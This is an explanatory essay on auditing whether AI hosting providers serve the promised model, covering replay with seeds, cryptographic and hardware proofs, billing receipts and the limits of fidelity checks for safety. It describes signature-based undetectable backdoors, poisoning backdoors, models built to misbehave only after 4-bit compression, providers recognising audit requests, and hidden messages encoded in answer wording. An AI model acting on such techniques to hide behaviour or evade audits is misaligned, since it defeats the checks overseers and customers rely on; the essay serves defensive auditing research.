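Removing names first is of limited help, because a replay has to use the exact text that the model received. Changing a name changes the scores of the tokens that follow. The customer can leave out whole conversations instead, but then the sample no longer represents its traffic. For example, if the provider handles long documents badly and the customer excludes all contracts, the audit may miss the fault.

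Keeping only a sample is more sensible. A customer with a million requests a month could save a random 1% of them, tell nobody which, and delete them after 90 days. That would still provide 10,000 requests a month, far more than most of these tests need. The customer's users should know about the sample, and some contracts or privacy laws may forbid the customer to share the text with an auditor.

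### Shared seeds

The simplest thing a willing provider can add is a sampling seed for every request, which lets an auditor replay ordinary traffic as well as answers generated at temperature zero. Karvonen and colleagues say this adds no overhead for the provider, since vLLM already accepts a seed as a standard setting and the answer itself serves as the evidence.

Customer logs and sampling seeds work especially well together. Checking answers logged during ordinary use keeps the provider from recognising a test, and the seed leaves it almost no room to return anything but the promised model's answer. The customer should choose the seed, or the provider should fix it before answering, so that neither can dispute it later. The customer then needs to trust only the reference and the tolerance for rounding. Outsiders still can't replay answers from a closed model.

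### Proofs for a random few requests

*IMMACULATE*, published in February 2026, describes a way to audit closed models without revealing them. The provider first publishes a hash of the model's weights, which commits it to that model. As it answers each request, the provider records the scores behind every choice of token or expert, which takes at most about a kilobyte per token. It sends the customer a hash of this record with the answer.

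The auditor sends requests as an ordinary customer would. It reveals its identity and demands a proof only after receiving an answer, when the provider can no longer change the record. The provider then reruns the request at full precision, forcing the rerun to choose the same tokens as the original, and proves how far the rerun's probabilities differ from the recorded ones at each step. If the rerun gives two tokens 70% and 30% and the original record gives them 58% and 42%, the distance is 0.12.

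Large distances were rare in honest service. With Llama 3 70B at 16 bits, 0.017% of steps had a distance above 0.1. The share rose to 1.7% at 8 bits and to 11% when the 8B model replaced the 70B model. A single audited request is still weak evidence of quantization, as the test detected only 1.3% to 10.3% of the 8-bit answers, compared with at least 42% of answers from a smaller model.

The team therefore needs many audits, and it assumes that a dishonest provider misbehaves on at least 10% of requests. If the auditor recognises one bad answer in a hundred, about 3,000 audited requests give a 95% chance of catching at least one. If the provider misbehaves on only 1% of requests, the auditor needs about 30,000. The 10% assumption is reasonable for a provider that cheats to save money, because cheating on a few requests saves little. It fits accidents poorly. Anthropic's 2025 routing error,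 for example, affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests for most of August.

Recording the scores slowed the service by 1% or less, but each proof took 400 to 900 times as long as the original answer. The team calls this negligible because it assumes auditors pick fewer than one request in 100,000. At 3,000 audits a day, that would require a service with more than 300 million requests a day. For a host with one million, the proofs would take as much running time as 1.2 million ordinary answers, even at the lower ratio, so a small host could handle far fewer audits.

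The published guarantee has two further weaknesses. The team puts the false positive rate below one in 100,000 requests, but it tested only 1,500 prompts and extrapolated from the most extreme honest answers. The team also promises auditing without trusted hardware, but its prototype produced the proofs inside a protected area of an Intel processor, so a customer would still have to trust Intel. Purely mathematical proofs would remove that dependence but require much more computation.

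The method also assumes that the provider can't recognise the auditor's requests before answering them. A provider could remove most of the doubt about this by letting ordinary customers demand proofs of their own past answers for as long as it keeps the records. Customers would still have to trust that the provider committed to the model that the developer tested and described, because a hash ties the provider to one set of weights but doesn't let outsiders check which model those weights belong to.

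### Cryptographic proofs, full and partial

A zero-knowledge proof lets a provider show that it carried out a stated computation without revealing the model's weights. The customer can check the proof without rerunning the model and without trusting a chip maker. But the proof is slow to produce. Among the earlier systems for which Karvonen and colleagues collected figures, one needed about 2,646 seconds per token for Llama 2 7B. Another, zkLLM from 2024, needed 803 seconds to prove one pass through the 13B model, or about 18 days for an answer of 2,000 tokens.

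Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, reran zkLLM on a consumer graphics card and measured 388 seconds for Llama 2 7B. zkLLM is two years old and newer systems may be faster, but the same team still judged full proofs infeasible for large models in 2026. According to *IMMACULATE*, existing systems such as zkLLM and zkGPT also require the model to use only whole-number arithmetic, which is inefficient on modern GPUs, so a provider would have to change the service to prove it.

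Anchuri and colleagues propose checking a small part of the computation instead. The provider commits to the model's weights in advance and, for each request, to all the intermediate values. The auditor then picks one of the final values at random and checks that it follows from the values that feed into it:

a_j = φ(Σ w_ij · a_i)

Here a_j is the chosen value, the a_i are the values that feed into it, the w_ij are the model's weights, and φ is a fixed function. If two values of 2 and 3 feed in with weights of 0.5 and −0.2, and φ leaves positive numbers unchanged, a_j should be 0.4. The auditor then picks one of the a_i at random, checks it the same way, and continues back to the input.

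| For Llama 2 7B | Sampled path | Full proof (zkLLM) |
|---|---|---|
| Provider's time | 5.8 milliseconds to commit | 388 seconds |
| Size of proof | About 3.4 megabytes | 183 kilobytes |
| Time to check | 12 milliseconds | 2.4 seconds |
| What it reveals | Some weights and intermediate values | Nothing about the weights |
| What it covers | One random path | The whole computation |

The sampled check relies on different models having different internal values almost everywhere. The team compared the base Llama 2 7B with its chat version and found differences in all 32 blocks, from about 0.013 in the first to 0.267 in the last. It also tried and failed to construct false records that would pass, but it doesn't claim to have ruled out better attempts. If only one value in a layer of 4,096 is wrong, a single path has at most a one-in-4,096 chance of finding it. The team left testing on quantized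 models to future work, though these are the substitution that customers of open-weight models have most reason to suspect. *TensorCommitments* (2026) proposes a related check, in which the provider commits to its intermediate values as a polynomial and the auditor verifies chosen points without rerunning the model.

Developers of closed models are unlikely to accept a check that reveals some of their weights each time it is run. Anchuri and colleagues suggest wrapping the sampled path in a zero-knowledge proof, which should take much less computing power than proving the whole computation, but they haven't built it.

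### Trusted hardware

Some processors can run a program in a protected area that the machine's owner can't read or alter. The chip signs a statement of which code and weights it loaded, and a customer can compare that statement with published hashes. Nvidia offers this on its Hopper and Blackwell GPUs. If every customer's connection goes to such a machine, the provider gains nothing by recognising a test, because the signed statement covers ordinary requests too.

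Cai and colleagues measured how much protection slowed Llama 3 8B on one H100 GPU. With a single request, output fell from 117 to 99 tokens per second, or about 15%. With 64 simultaneous requests, which is closer to commercial use, output fell by only 3%, although the first token took 16% longer to arrive. These figures are for one small model on one GPU, whereas the largest models need many GPUs.

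Adoption is a bigger obstacle than speed. Providers that use Google's TPUs or Amazon's Inferentia chips can't simply switch on Nvidia's feature, and Anthropic, for example, runs Claude on three families of chips. Outsiders also have to be able to inspect the serving software, since they can learn little from a signed hash of secret code. Cai and colleagues consider trusted hardware the most robust answer to substitution, but they acknowledge that customers must then trust the chip's manufacturer instead of the provider.

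Customers also can't learn from attestation whether the attested software works properly. If a host had run Kimi K2 in a protected area with the version of vLLM that dropped a template setting, the chip would have correctly confirmed the right weights and the published code, but most tool calls would still have failed. Customers would need ordinary quality tests as well.

### Receipts for tokens

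Billing is a separate problem because providers often charge for hidden reasoning, the text a model writes before its visible answer. *IMMACULATE* points out that overstating the amount of reasoning leaves no trace in the answer, so no test of the answers can detect it. The paper argues that its proofs would catch this but does not test the claim.

*Where Did My Tokens Go?* (Du, Feng and colleagues, November 2026) deals with bills that pass through several companies. Suppose an AI agent makes two calls through a reseller, one costing 3 cents and the other 1 cent. The reseller lists the 3-cent receipt twice and omits the 1-cent receipt. Both entries are copies of a genuine receipt and they add up to the 6 cents billed, but the customer owes only 4 cents.

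In the TokenProv system, the customer signs a statement of which models the agent may use and how much it may spend. Whenever one company passes a call to the next, both sign for it, and the provider signs a receipt for the tokens and the charge. An auditor then checks that every call the provider accepted has exactly one receipt. This would let a customer see the provider's own count instead of a reseller's version of it. Some of the surplus tokens in the October reseller study might have appeared in the resellers' versions.

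TokenProv's extra processing took 54 to 66 milliseconds per request while the service was running; with one of the models, requests took around 19 seconds. The evidence takes up about 140 kilobytes per request, or 140 gigabytes per million requests. In one set of tests, the auditor rejected all 1,600 falsified submissions, although their signatures were valid. A scheme that only authenticated each record on its own accepted the first falsified submission in all 100 rounds of attack. A third scheme, which also matched the records against one another but lacked TokenProv's further checks on the provider, rejected all 1,600 and took about 12 milliseconds less than TokenProv. The benefit in that test therefore came from matching the records.

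The proofs that the team timed cover the calculation of the charge, not the running of the model. A provider that signed for 5,000 reasoning tokens after generating 3,000 would pass unless it also had to prove the computation or run it on trusted hardware. The system also depends on some of the companies being honest. When the agent's software and the reseller worked together to hide a call, the audit accepted the result in all 500 trials. Anonymous resellers would have little reason to join.

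### Claims that need the provider's help

| Claim | What an outsider can do alone | What the provider has to add |
|---|---|---|
| The host ran the named open-weight model on the test requests | Test it against the published weights | Nothing, though a full specification reduces false alarms |
| It did the same for a customer's traffic last month | Test a large enough sample of the customer's logs | A seed for each request allows a smaller sample and a stricter test |
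| It produced this particular short answer correctly | Detect only gross faults | Activation fingerprints with a seed, a proof or an attestation |
| The developer of a closed model served the version it described | Notice changes in behaviour | A commitment to the tested weights, with proofs or attestation |
| The provider sent the answer in this log | Show that nobody has changed the log since a given date | A signature on the answer |
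| The model generated every hidden token on the bill | Compare the count with similar requests | Proof or attestation of the computation as well as the charge |

Customers of open-weight models who keep records can find out a good deal without anyone's permission, but customers of closed models depend on the developer for any firm claim about which weights produced their responses.

A seed and a signature are the most reasonable first requests. The seed requires no extra computation, and Du and colleagues needed less than a millisecond to sign a receipt on a laptop. Neither proves much alone, but together they would let a customer of an open-weight host show a third party, even months later, who sent an ordinary answer and whether the promised model would have written it.

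## What a passed check does and does not show about safety

Once a host has passed a careful check, its customers have good reason to believe that it runs the model it advertises. They may then be tempted to reason like this:

1. Evaluators tested the reference model and found it safe.
2. The service matches the reference.
3. So the service is safe.

Customers who accept this argument rely on more than the check established. The evaluators may have tested a different version of the model, and the service may differ from the reference on requests that nobody sampled. A service can also be dangerous for reasons unrelated to its model.

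### Faithful copies of unsafe models

A host that reproduces a model perfectly also reproduces its faults. Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, gave the small open-weight model Llama-3.2-3B 400 jailbreak prompts, which disguise a request to get around a model's safety training. At full precision, the model did at least part of what the prompt asked 45.0% of the time. A host serving those exact weights would pass any fidelity check and comply with these prompts just as often.

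A 4-bit copy of the same model would probably fail a strict check, yet it complied with only 34.8% of the prompts. So a failed check doesn't show that a service is more dangerous than the reference either.

The evaluation may also have understated the danger. In another of Kaya's tests, an automated judge found harmful content in 21.1% of replies from the model Qwen2.5-3B, but Kaya's own labels put the share at 38.3%. Much of the gap came from replies that the test cut off after 128 tokens. The judge tended to flag only harmful content that had already appeared, while Kaya also counted replies that had clearly begun to deliver it. A customer who reads only the published percentage can't tell where replies were cut off or what counted as harmful.

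Even a good evaluation covers only one version with particular safeguards. For example, a finding that Claude Fable 5 is safe does not show whether Claude Mythos 5 is, because the two have the same weights but different safeguards. For open-weight models, a developer might test its own chat service with a filter and then publish only the weights. A host could serve exactly those weights without the filter that produced the good result. Before relying on an evaluation, a customer should compare the version, precision, system prompt and filters that were evaluated with the specification that the auditor used.

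### What compression does to refusals

The deployed model is likely to differ from the tested one in numerical precision, because hosts often compress a model that its evaluators tested at full precision. Recent studies disagree about whether compression makes models less safe.

Kaya compared three small chat models with compressed copies of themselves. Besides the jailbreak test, Kaya gave the models 562 harmful requests, started each reply with the first eight tokens of a compliant answer, and recorded whether the model carried on. In *Jagged Robustness*, Agnihotri, Xu and Vath (2026) gave 300 unsafe requests to Qwen3-4B and three compressed versions of it. Two versions simply had their weights rounded, one to 8 bits (INT8) and one to 4 (INT4). The third used AWQ, a 4-bit method that uses sample text to choose the rounded values. *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* (2026) reports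 how compressing a model's cache affected its answers to 320 harmful requests.

| Model and compression | What the figures measure | Original | Compressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, 4-bit weights | Harmful continuations of a reply already started | 18.0% | 24.2% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, 4-bit weights | Compliance with jailbreak prompts | 45.0% | 34.8% |
| Qwen3-4B, INT8 | Compliance with unsafe requests | 14.7% | 13.3% |
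| Qwen3-4B, AWQ | Compliance with unsafe requests | 14.7% | 11.0% |
| Qwen3-4B, INT4 | Compliance with unsafe requests | 14.7% | 19.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, 4-bit cache | Harmful requests not refused | 34.7% | 35.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, 2-bit cache | Harmful requests not refused | 34.7% | 65.3% |

Some of these differences are weak evidence. The INT4 version of Qwen3-4B complied with about 57 of the 300 unsafe requests and the original with 44, a gap that chance could easily produce. Agnihotri and colleagues found stronger evidence with deceptive requests, where INT4 raised compliance from 42.7% to 53.7%. In a smaller model, Qwen3-1.7B, INT4 raised compliance with unsafe requests from 56.7% to 77.6%. But 42% of the INT4 version's replies were repetitive enough to count as incoherent, so part of that rise may reflect degraded output rather than a greater tendency to comply.

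Kaya's result for Llama is statistically much firmer. But the 4-bit copy also refused 5.7 percentage points more of the harmless requests written in the style of a jailbreak, so compression seems to have made the model more likely to refuse requests in that style, and not necessarily better at recognising harm.

The most alarming figures come from *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026). Of 11 copies compressed to 4 bits with AWQ or a similar method called GPTQ, seven kept the quality of their answers, but their refusal rates for harmful requests fell by 12 to 68 percentage points. In the worst case, the answer-quality score of a GPTQ copy of Llama 3.2 1B rose by 8.5 points while its refusal rate fell by 68. Kaya's summary of the paper gives a maximum drop of 57 points, so the exact size is uncertain. With either figure, a host that checked only quality would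 have approved the copy.

Kaya's experiments suggest why the studies disagree. Compressing a model adds a small rounding error to each weight. Kaya built copies with errors of the same size but in a random pattern, and on average these copies refused about as often as the original. When Kaya reversed the sign of the real rounding error, the estimated effect on refusals reversed too, and doubling the error made the effect larger. So the pattern of rounding matters, and it differs between compression methods. Compressing Qwen2.5-3B with AWQ made it more compliant, as the default 4-bit method had done, but AWQ had no measurable effect on Llama-3.2-3B. A third 4-bit format, Q4_K_M, changed neither model's compliance.

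A label such as "4-bit" is therefore not specific enough to show that a safety result for one copy applies to another, and even the name of the compression method may not be. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (2026) describes an attempt to rebuild a published compressed file exactly. When the researchers recomputed the statistics that guide the rounding instead of using the publisher's, 141 of the file's 335 blocks of weights changed. Nobody has shown that such a change affects refusals, but Kaya's results give a reason to test the exact file a host serves.

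The evidence on 8-bit weights is more reassuring. None of Kaya's 8-bit copies showed a statistically significant shift in harmful behaviour after correction for the number of tests, and the INT8 changes Agnihotri and colleagues measured on the 4-billion-parameter model were small enough to be due to chance. Secret 8-bit compression is also the hardest departure to detect by checking outputs, so auditors seem to be weakest where the harm to safety is smallest. But all the models tested are small, and results for a 3-billion-parameter model may not hold for one a hundred times larger.

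### How close is close enough

A customer might hope that a close enough match would settle the matter without a separate safety test. In principle it can. Let *d* be the largest difference between the probabilities that the service and the reference give to any set of answers. Harmful answers are one such set, so

|harmful rate of the service − harmful rate of the reference| ≤ d

If *d* is 2% and the reference gives harmful answers to 5% of some group of requests, the service gives harmful answers to between 3% and 7% of that group.

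But audits usually measure differences token by token rather than *d* for whole answers, and those differences can add up. If the service's probabilities differ from the reference's by 1% at every step, *d* for a 200-token answer could be as large as 1 − 0.99^200, or about 87%, which would make the guarantee almost useless. Most of the resulting changes would be harmless differences in wording, but the token score doesn't distinguish them from changed refusals.

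Kaya tested a copy of Llama-3.2-3B with only half the usual 4-bit rounding error. The average log-probability it gave to the original model's answers changed by 0.005 per token, which Kaya thinks is probably too little for an ordinary quality check to detect. Yet the share of jailbreak prompts it complied with fell by 5.8 percentage points.

Changes in refusal behavior are easy to miss in an average over all tokens, because the first few tokens of a reply largely determine whether the model refuses. If compression changes the first five tokens of a 500-token answer, 99% of the tokens may look normal. Many audits also use everyday chat prompts that give the model no reason to refuse. To draw any conclusion about safety, an auditor should include requests the model ought to refuse and score the beginnings of those replies separately.

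### Requests that nobody sampled

Karvonen and colleagues argue that an auditor can trust a provider's whole service after checking a sample, because systematic faults show up consistently in randomly chosen outputs. This argument is reasonable for faults like the wrong precision or a broken template, but it doesn't hold for behaviour that appears only on rare requests.

By the 3/n rule, an audit that finds no faults in 3,000 answers is still consistent with a fault rate as high as one in 1,000. A service that handles a million requests a day could therefore give 1,000 faulty answers daily without contradicting the audit. To lower that limit to one a day, the auditor would need to check three million answers without finding a fault, and be able to recognise any fault among them.

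The bound also assumes that customers' requests resemble the sample. Suppose a model gives dangerous advice about one medicine, and one request in 100,000 mentions it. A random sample of 3,000 requests has a 3% chance of including a request that mentions it. The auditor can do much better by writing 50 questions about medicines, but must first guess that medicines are the problem.

The choice of test language can hide a fault in the same way. *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* (2026) compares models before and after compression on harmful requests in English, Korean and Arabic. For one model compressed with GPTQ, the safety score fell by 0.1 points in English but by 6.8 and 9.1 in the other two languages, so an auditor who tested only in English would have reported almost no change.

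### What the backdoor theorem proves

Someone who wants to hide a behaviour in a model can make it far rarer than any accidental fault. One way is a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a secret input triggers. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, give the example of a bank that pays another company to train a model to judge loan applications. A dishonest trainer could make the model approve anyone who changes a few digits of the requested amount in the right way, and then sell approvals to applicants. The bank would find nothing wrong when it tested the model on ordinary applications.

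Their construction uses a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but that anyone with the matching public key can verify. The trainer adds the verification step to an ordinary model *h* and treats one part of each input, *m*, as a message and another part, *s*, as its possible signature:

backdoored model(m, s) = the attacker's chosen output, if *s* is a valid signature of *m*; otherwise h(m, s)

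Ordinary inputs almost never contain a valid signature, so the two models give the same output. The attacker triggers the backdoor by replacing *s* with a valid signature of *m*.

Goldwasser and colleagues prove that a tester without the secret key can't feasibly find a single input on which the two models differ, even if the tester can query both. An auditor with a perfect reference is in this position. Suppose the only way to trigger the backdoor were to guess a 128-bit code. An auditor who tried a billion codes a second for a year would have about one chance in 10^22 of finding it.

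The proof assumes, as most of modern cryptography does, that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. It also assumes that the tester has a realistic amount of computing power. The proof covers classifiers, which sort inputs into categories, but a chat model's text inputs also seem long enough to contain a signature. It doesn't show how many deployed models have backdoors, and it doesn't apply to accidental faults, which nobody has designed to stay hidden.

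Someone who can examine the weights may still notice the verification step, because this construction does not disguise it. Goldwasser and colleagues also built backdoors that stay hidden even from a tester who has the weights and the training data, but only in networks with one hidden layer and randomly chosen features.

If the host added the backdoor, the served model differs from the reference, but the auditor has no practical way to find an input that reveals the difference. If the backdoor is in the developer's own weights, the served model and the reference respond identically even to the secret trigger, so no comparison between them can reveal it.

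Customer logs offer a partial way around the theorem in the first case. The auditor can't invent a working trigger, but an attacker who uses one puts it in the traffic. If a customer's software read the trigger in a web page or document and passed it to the model, the customer's log contains both the trigger and the strange answer, and replaying the request on clean weights would probably produce a different answer. The log would not contain triggers sent from the attacker's own account.

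*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) gives a more hopeful result for backdoors that an attacker plants by slipping examples into the training data. The model has to learn the trigger rule from the attacker's labelled examples, so a defender with as many labelled examples can learn the rule by running the same training procedure. An attacker can't plant a rule this way if it is too hard to learn from examples.

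Kaneko tested the argument on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. When the secret rule was simple, the attacker's success and the defender's reconstruction improved together, but when it was based on a hard cryptographic problem, neither did better than chance. The defender needs the weights and inputs labelled as triggers or harmless, but someone auditing an open-weight host has the weights and usually no examples of the trigger. Reconstructing a known backdoor is also different from discovering that one exists. The result doesn't cover attackers who write the rule directly into the weights, as Goldwasser and colleagues' host could.

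### Safeguards outside the model

A host can run an unsafe service even with perfect weights and no backdoor. Suppose two hosts serve the same model, but one adds a filter that blocks requests for help with weapons. Their answers match on ordinary questions, but the filtered host diverges from the bare model on questions about weapons. A careless auditor could mark the filtered host down for this difference, even though it is safer.

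| Safeguard | What the answers can reveal | What an auditor would need to judge it |
|---|---|---|
| Filters on requests and answers | Whether the service blocked the requests that the auditor tried | The filter's rules, and tests of the filter by itself |
| System prompt | Its effect on the sampled answers | The full text and a dated record of changes |
| Tools | Which actions the model tried to take | The permissions, approval steps and records of actions |
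| Account controls | How the service treats the auditor's account | The rules for suspending users and records of their use |
| Data retention | Nothing | Storage and deletion records |
| Security of the weights | Almost nothing | A review of the machines and of who has access |

From a refusal, an auditor can tell that some part of the service blocked the request, but often not which part. If the model itself refused, the protection may remain after the filter is changed, but if only a filter blocked the request, the protection is lost as soon as the host switches that filter off.

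Account controls are difficult to test from outside because they depend on a user's history. A provider might suspend anyone who repeatedly asks for help with hacking, but an auditor who sends 200 harmless questions from one account will never trigger that rule. To test it, the auditor would have to behave like an attacker, which would probably breach the provider's terms.

The remaining safeguards have almost no effect on the text a service returns. A provider that deletes customers' conversations after a day can return exactly the same answers as one that keeps them for ten years. A thief who stole a developer's weights could run them faithfully enough to pass every fidelity check.

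### What a passed check adds to an evaluation

Fidelity checks are still useful for safety. A published evaluation describes the model that the evaluators tested, and without a check a customer has little reason to think it also describes the service. The shadow API study found services that scored well above or below the official model on harmful answers. If a service passes a check, it probably behaves much as the evaluated model did on requests like those sampled.

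The conclusion is stronger if the auditor repeats part of the safety evaluation on the service. Kaya's method suits this because it compares both versions on the same requests and counts only those where their behaviour differed. In the jailbreak test, only the original complied on 54 prompts, and only the 4-bit copy complied on 13. If compression had no overall effect, those 67 disagreements should have split about evenly, and a split this uneven would occur by chance less than once in a million tests.

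A few changed refusals are not enough to accuse a host. Kaya's 8-bit copies changed the judge's verdict on 3% to 10% of harmful requests in the test with a reply already started, but the changes in opposite directions nearly cancelled out. *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* similarly reports that Mistral-7B refused 107 requests with a 4-bit cache, down from 114. It stopped refusing 23 requests and began refusing 16 others. An auditor who published only the 23 would have made the host look much worse than it was.

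Fidelity checks can also expose deliberately altered weights. An attacker can build a model that behaves well when evaluators test it at full precision but misbehaves after a host compresses it to 4 bits. *Detecting 4-Bit Adversaries at the Token Level*, a 2026 workshop study, tested whether Token-DiFR could catch such attacks, using three small models, two 4-bit formats and three kinds of malicious behaviour, such as writing insecure code.

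At first the test was no use because it also flagged honest 4-bit copies. It compared 4-bit answers with a full-precision reference, and rounding alone was enough to trigger a flag. The researchers then measured an honest copy at the same precision and used its score as the baseline, which they call precision-matched calibration. Suppose, with invented numbers, that honest 16-bit copies score up to 0.02 and an honest 4-bit copy scores 0.05. A limit of 0.02 would flag every 4-bit host. If the auditor instead expects about 0.05 from a 4-bit host, a score of 0.05 is normal and 0.09 suggests somebody has changed the weights.

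With matched baselines, the test flagged every malicious model the researchers tried and none of the honest ones. This is good evidence that calibration was the problem, but the malicious models were all made with one attack method, and the largest had only a few billion parameters. An attack that altered fewer answers would be harder to detect, and one built like Goldwasser and colleagues' signature backdoor could evade the test entirely.

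The method also needs a trustworthy original model. If an auditor compresses the attacker's file to make the baseline, the baseline will misbehave in the same way and the service will pass. The auditor should start from the developer's own weights and use the host's stated method of compression, but this again requires rebuilding a compressed file exactly, which is difficult.

Replays could also help protect the model's weights. An intruder on a provider's servers could smuggle out stolen data by encoding it in the wording of ordinary-looking answers. Karvonen and colleagues note that a fixed sampling seed leaves little room for this, because where a token doesn't match the reference, usually only two or three alternatives are plausible. A provider could replay its own outgoing answers to look for hidden messages, although thieves could still copy the weights by another route.

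### Whether outputs are enough evidence

In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) argue more broadly against relying on outputs. They distinguish black-box access, which lets an auditor send requests and read answers, from white-box access to a model's weights and internal computations. A third category, "outside-the-box" access, covers documents such as training records, internal test results and deployment details.

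Some researchers argue that no finite number of questions can guarantee how a system will behave without further assumptions. An auditor who can only question the system has to guess which inputs matter, can't study a filter separately from the model behind it, and may be misled if the developer has tuned the system to the test. White-box access lets the auditor also examine the model's internals. For example, suppose an auditor wants to know whether a chatbot flatters users by agreeing with their politics. Asking questions can reveal examples of flattery but can't rule it out. Showing that the model's internal state carries no information about the user's politics would be much stronger evidence.

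An auditor with the weights can also train the model a little further to see whether dangerous abilities return. Casper and colleagues cite studies in which training on a few harmful examples almost entirely undid a model's safety training. This risk matters especially for open-weight models because anyone can retrain them. An auditor who only reads a host's answers learns nothing about this risk.

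The 2024 paper *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* calls black-box access "minimally necessary" because it provides concrete evidence about the specific system under audit. Inspecting weights in a laboratory won't reveal that a host later added a bad system prompt. Black-box results are only guaranteed to reflect how the system behaves in practice if the provider treats the auditor like any other customer and the tested endpoint is the one customers use, so the paper goes too far in describing that guarantee as unconditional.

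White-box access has limits too, because methods for interpreting a model's internal state are still imperfect, as Casper and colleagues acknowledge. One such method failed in Kaya's study. Researchers had previously identified a direction in these models' internal activations that controls refusal, and Kaya measured how far compression moved each model along it to try to predict which copies would refuse less. Several compressed copies of Qwen2.5-3B moved nearly as far as the more compliant one but did not comply more often themselves. Anyone who relied on the internal measurement would have raised false alarms that a few hundred ordinary test prompts could have corrected.

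A sample can still support some conclusions, despite the argument about finite questions. If an auditor draws requests at random from real traffic, and later traffic resembles it, the 3/n rule limits the *average* fault rate. That resemblance is the further assumption that Casper and colleagues say is needed. It is often reasonable for accidents but rarely when an attacker chooses the requests. Outputs can therefore support a claim about a host's ordinary service. Showing that a model has no dangerous hidden behaviour requires more access, and even full access may not be enough to prove it.

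Developers may object that deeper access could leak their weights. Casper and colleagues suggest that auditors could run tests through a restricted interface that never releases the weights, or work on the developer's premises under confidentiality agreements. They compare this with the International Atomic Energy Agency, which sends more than 300 inspectors to nuclear sites.

The two kinds of audit could be combined. A small team with inside access could examine one exact build of a model, along with its filters, and publish a dated report that identifies the build. Outsiders could then check cheaply and often whether services sold under the model's name still match that build. Each new compressed copy would need its own safety test before anyone applied the report to it.

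## Assurances for customers and the rules behind them

A company deciding whether to run its help desk on a rented model needs an assurance, meaning a statement of what the service does, which dates it covers, and how confident the auditor is. Ideally, somebody will also pay if the statement turns out to be wrong. A match rate of 98% is little help to a company making this decision.

### Four assurances, from weakest to strongest

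The weakest assurance is a disclosed configuration. The provider states what it runs, and nobody checks:

> From 1 December 2026, every request to this endpoint runs on Model X, revision 4f2a, with 8-bit weights and a 16-bit cache. The default temperature is 1.0. The provider adds no system prompt and uses no fallback model. No outside party has verified these statements.

A provider that promises to serve every request with the model it names breaks that promise if it sends a single request to another model. Anthropic's 2025 routing error would have broken such a promise on its first day. Customers have only the provider's word that the promise is kept, but the disclosure is still useful because an auditor needs a specification to test against.

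A dated spot check adds evidence from outside:

> Between 1 and 7 December 2026, the auditor sent this endpoint 300 prompts from real conversations at temperature zero and replayed the answers on the published weights at 8-bit precision. No answer diverged as much as a clearly different model's would. The auditor is therefore 95% confident that a clearly different model answered fewer than 1% of requests like these. The auditor did not test other temperatures, tool calls or safety, and cannot rule out that the provider recognised the test.

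The 1% comes from the 3/n rule. The statement is false if more than 1% of such requests went to another model and the auditor happened to miss them all. A faulty reference could also make it false. It stays true even if the provider switches to a cheaper model on 8 December, so customers shouldn't rely on it for long.

Continuing random audits of a customer's own traffic deal with both the date and the risk of recognition:

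> From October to December 2026, the auditor picked 3,000 of this customer's logged requests at random, after the provider had answered them, and replayed each answer with its sampling seed. No answer differed from its replay by more than the agreed limit. With 95% confidence, fewer than 0.1% of the customer's requests that quarter received an answer that exceeded the limit. The audit does not cover differences too small to show in one answer, or conversations that the customer withheld for privacy.

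This would be false if the customer's log was incomplete, if the selection was not random, or if a larger share of answers was bad and the sample missed them by chance. The statement can also be true for the quarter and still hide a bad day. If a fault hit 5% of requests on one day and none on the other 91, it would affect about 0.05% of the quarter's requests, and the audit would miss it about 20% of the time. A customer who worries about bad days could ask for weekly figures, but with about 230 audited requests a week, the limit for any one week rises to 1.3%.

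The strongest assurance is an attestation of each answer, which here means a signature from protected hardware:

> From 1 December 2026 until the provider publishes new hashes, each answer carries a signature that the customer can check against the published serving software and the weights of Model X. If the signature is valid, that software and those weights produced the answer. This assurance depends on the security of the chip and its maker's keys. It does not cover the answer's quality or safety, or any filter or router outside the protected area.

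This statement has no percentage because nobody has taken a sample. It would be false if somebody stole a signing key, or if a flaw let the provider attach a valid signature to text from another program.

The ranking covers only evidence about which model ran, so even a customer with attestation should want an occasional quality check. For a closed model, the developer would also have to give an auditor access to replay the answers or examine the attested weights.

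### What accountants mean by assurance

Accountants distinguish between reasonable and limited assurance. For reasonable assurance, the auditor collects enough evidence to make a wrong conclusion unlikely, then gives a positive opinion, such as "the accounts are fairly presented in all material respects". For limited assurance, the auditor does less work, mostly asking managers questions and checking whether figures look plausible, then gives a negative conclusion, that nothing came to the auditor's attention to suggest the accounts are materially wrong. ISAE 3000, the international standard for assurance on matters other than past accounts, uses the same two levels. On such matters, American accountants call a reasonable assurance engagement an examination and a limited assurance engagement a review.

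A spot check is closest to limited assurance, because the auditor has done a modest amount of work and found nothing wrong. Random audits of a full log, together with the provider's deployment records, might justify a positive opinion.

Auditing an AI service differs from auditing financial accounts in several ways, though. An accountant can confirm a balance with a bank and trace a payment to an invoice, but someone testing an endpoint from outside has no such records. Accountants can also express errors in money and ignore those below a certain sum. No single threshold suits every customer of an AI service, because one bad answer in 1,000 may be trivial to a company that sorts emails and serious to a hospital.

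The 95% figure in a test result also covers much less than an accountant's opinion, because it accounts only for random variation in the sample. If the auditor loaded the wrong chat template, the conclusion can be wrong even when the calculation is correct. An accountant is supposed to consider that kind of mistake before signing.

Timing may be the biggest difference between auditing accounts and auditing an AI service. A company's accounts for 2025 stop changing once the year is over, but a provider can replace a model overnight. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, warn that a conclusion about an AI system may become misleading within days or weeks. They propose that auditors state the conditions under which each finding holds, and that the finding lapse automatically when a key condition is no longer met. For a hosted model, the conditions could be the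 model revision, the numerical precision and the version of the serving software. The finding would then lapse as soon as the provider upgraded that software, even if nothing had gone wrong.

The same paper proposes four AI Assurance Levels for audits of leading developers. They differ mainly in how much the auditor takes on trust:

| Level | What the auditor can do | Status |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Assess particular systems, relying heavily on information from the company | The best current practice, and the proposed baseline |
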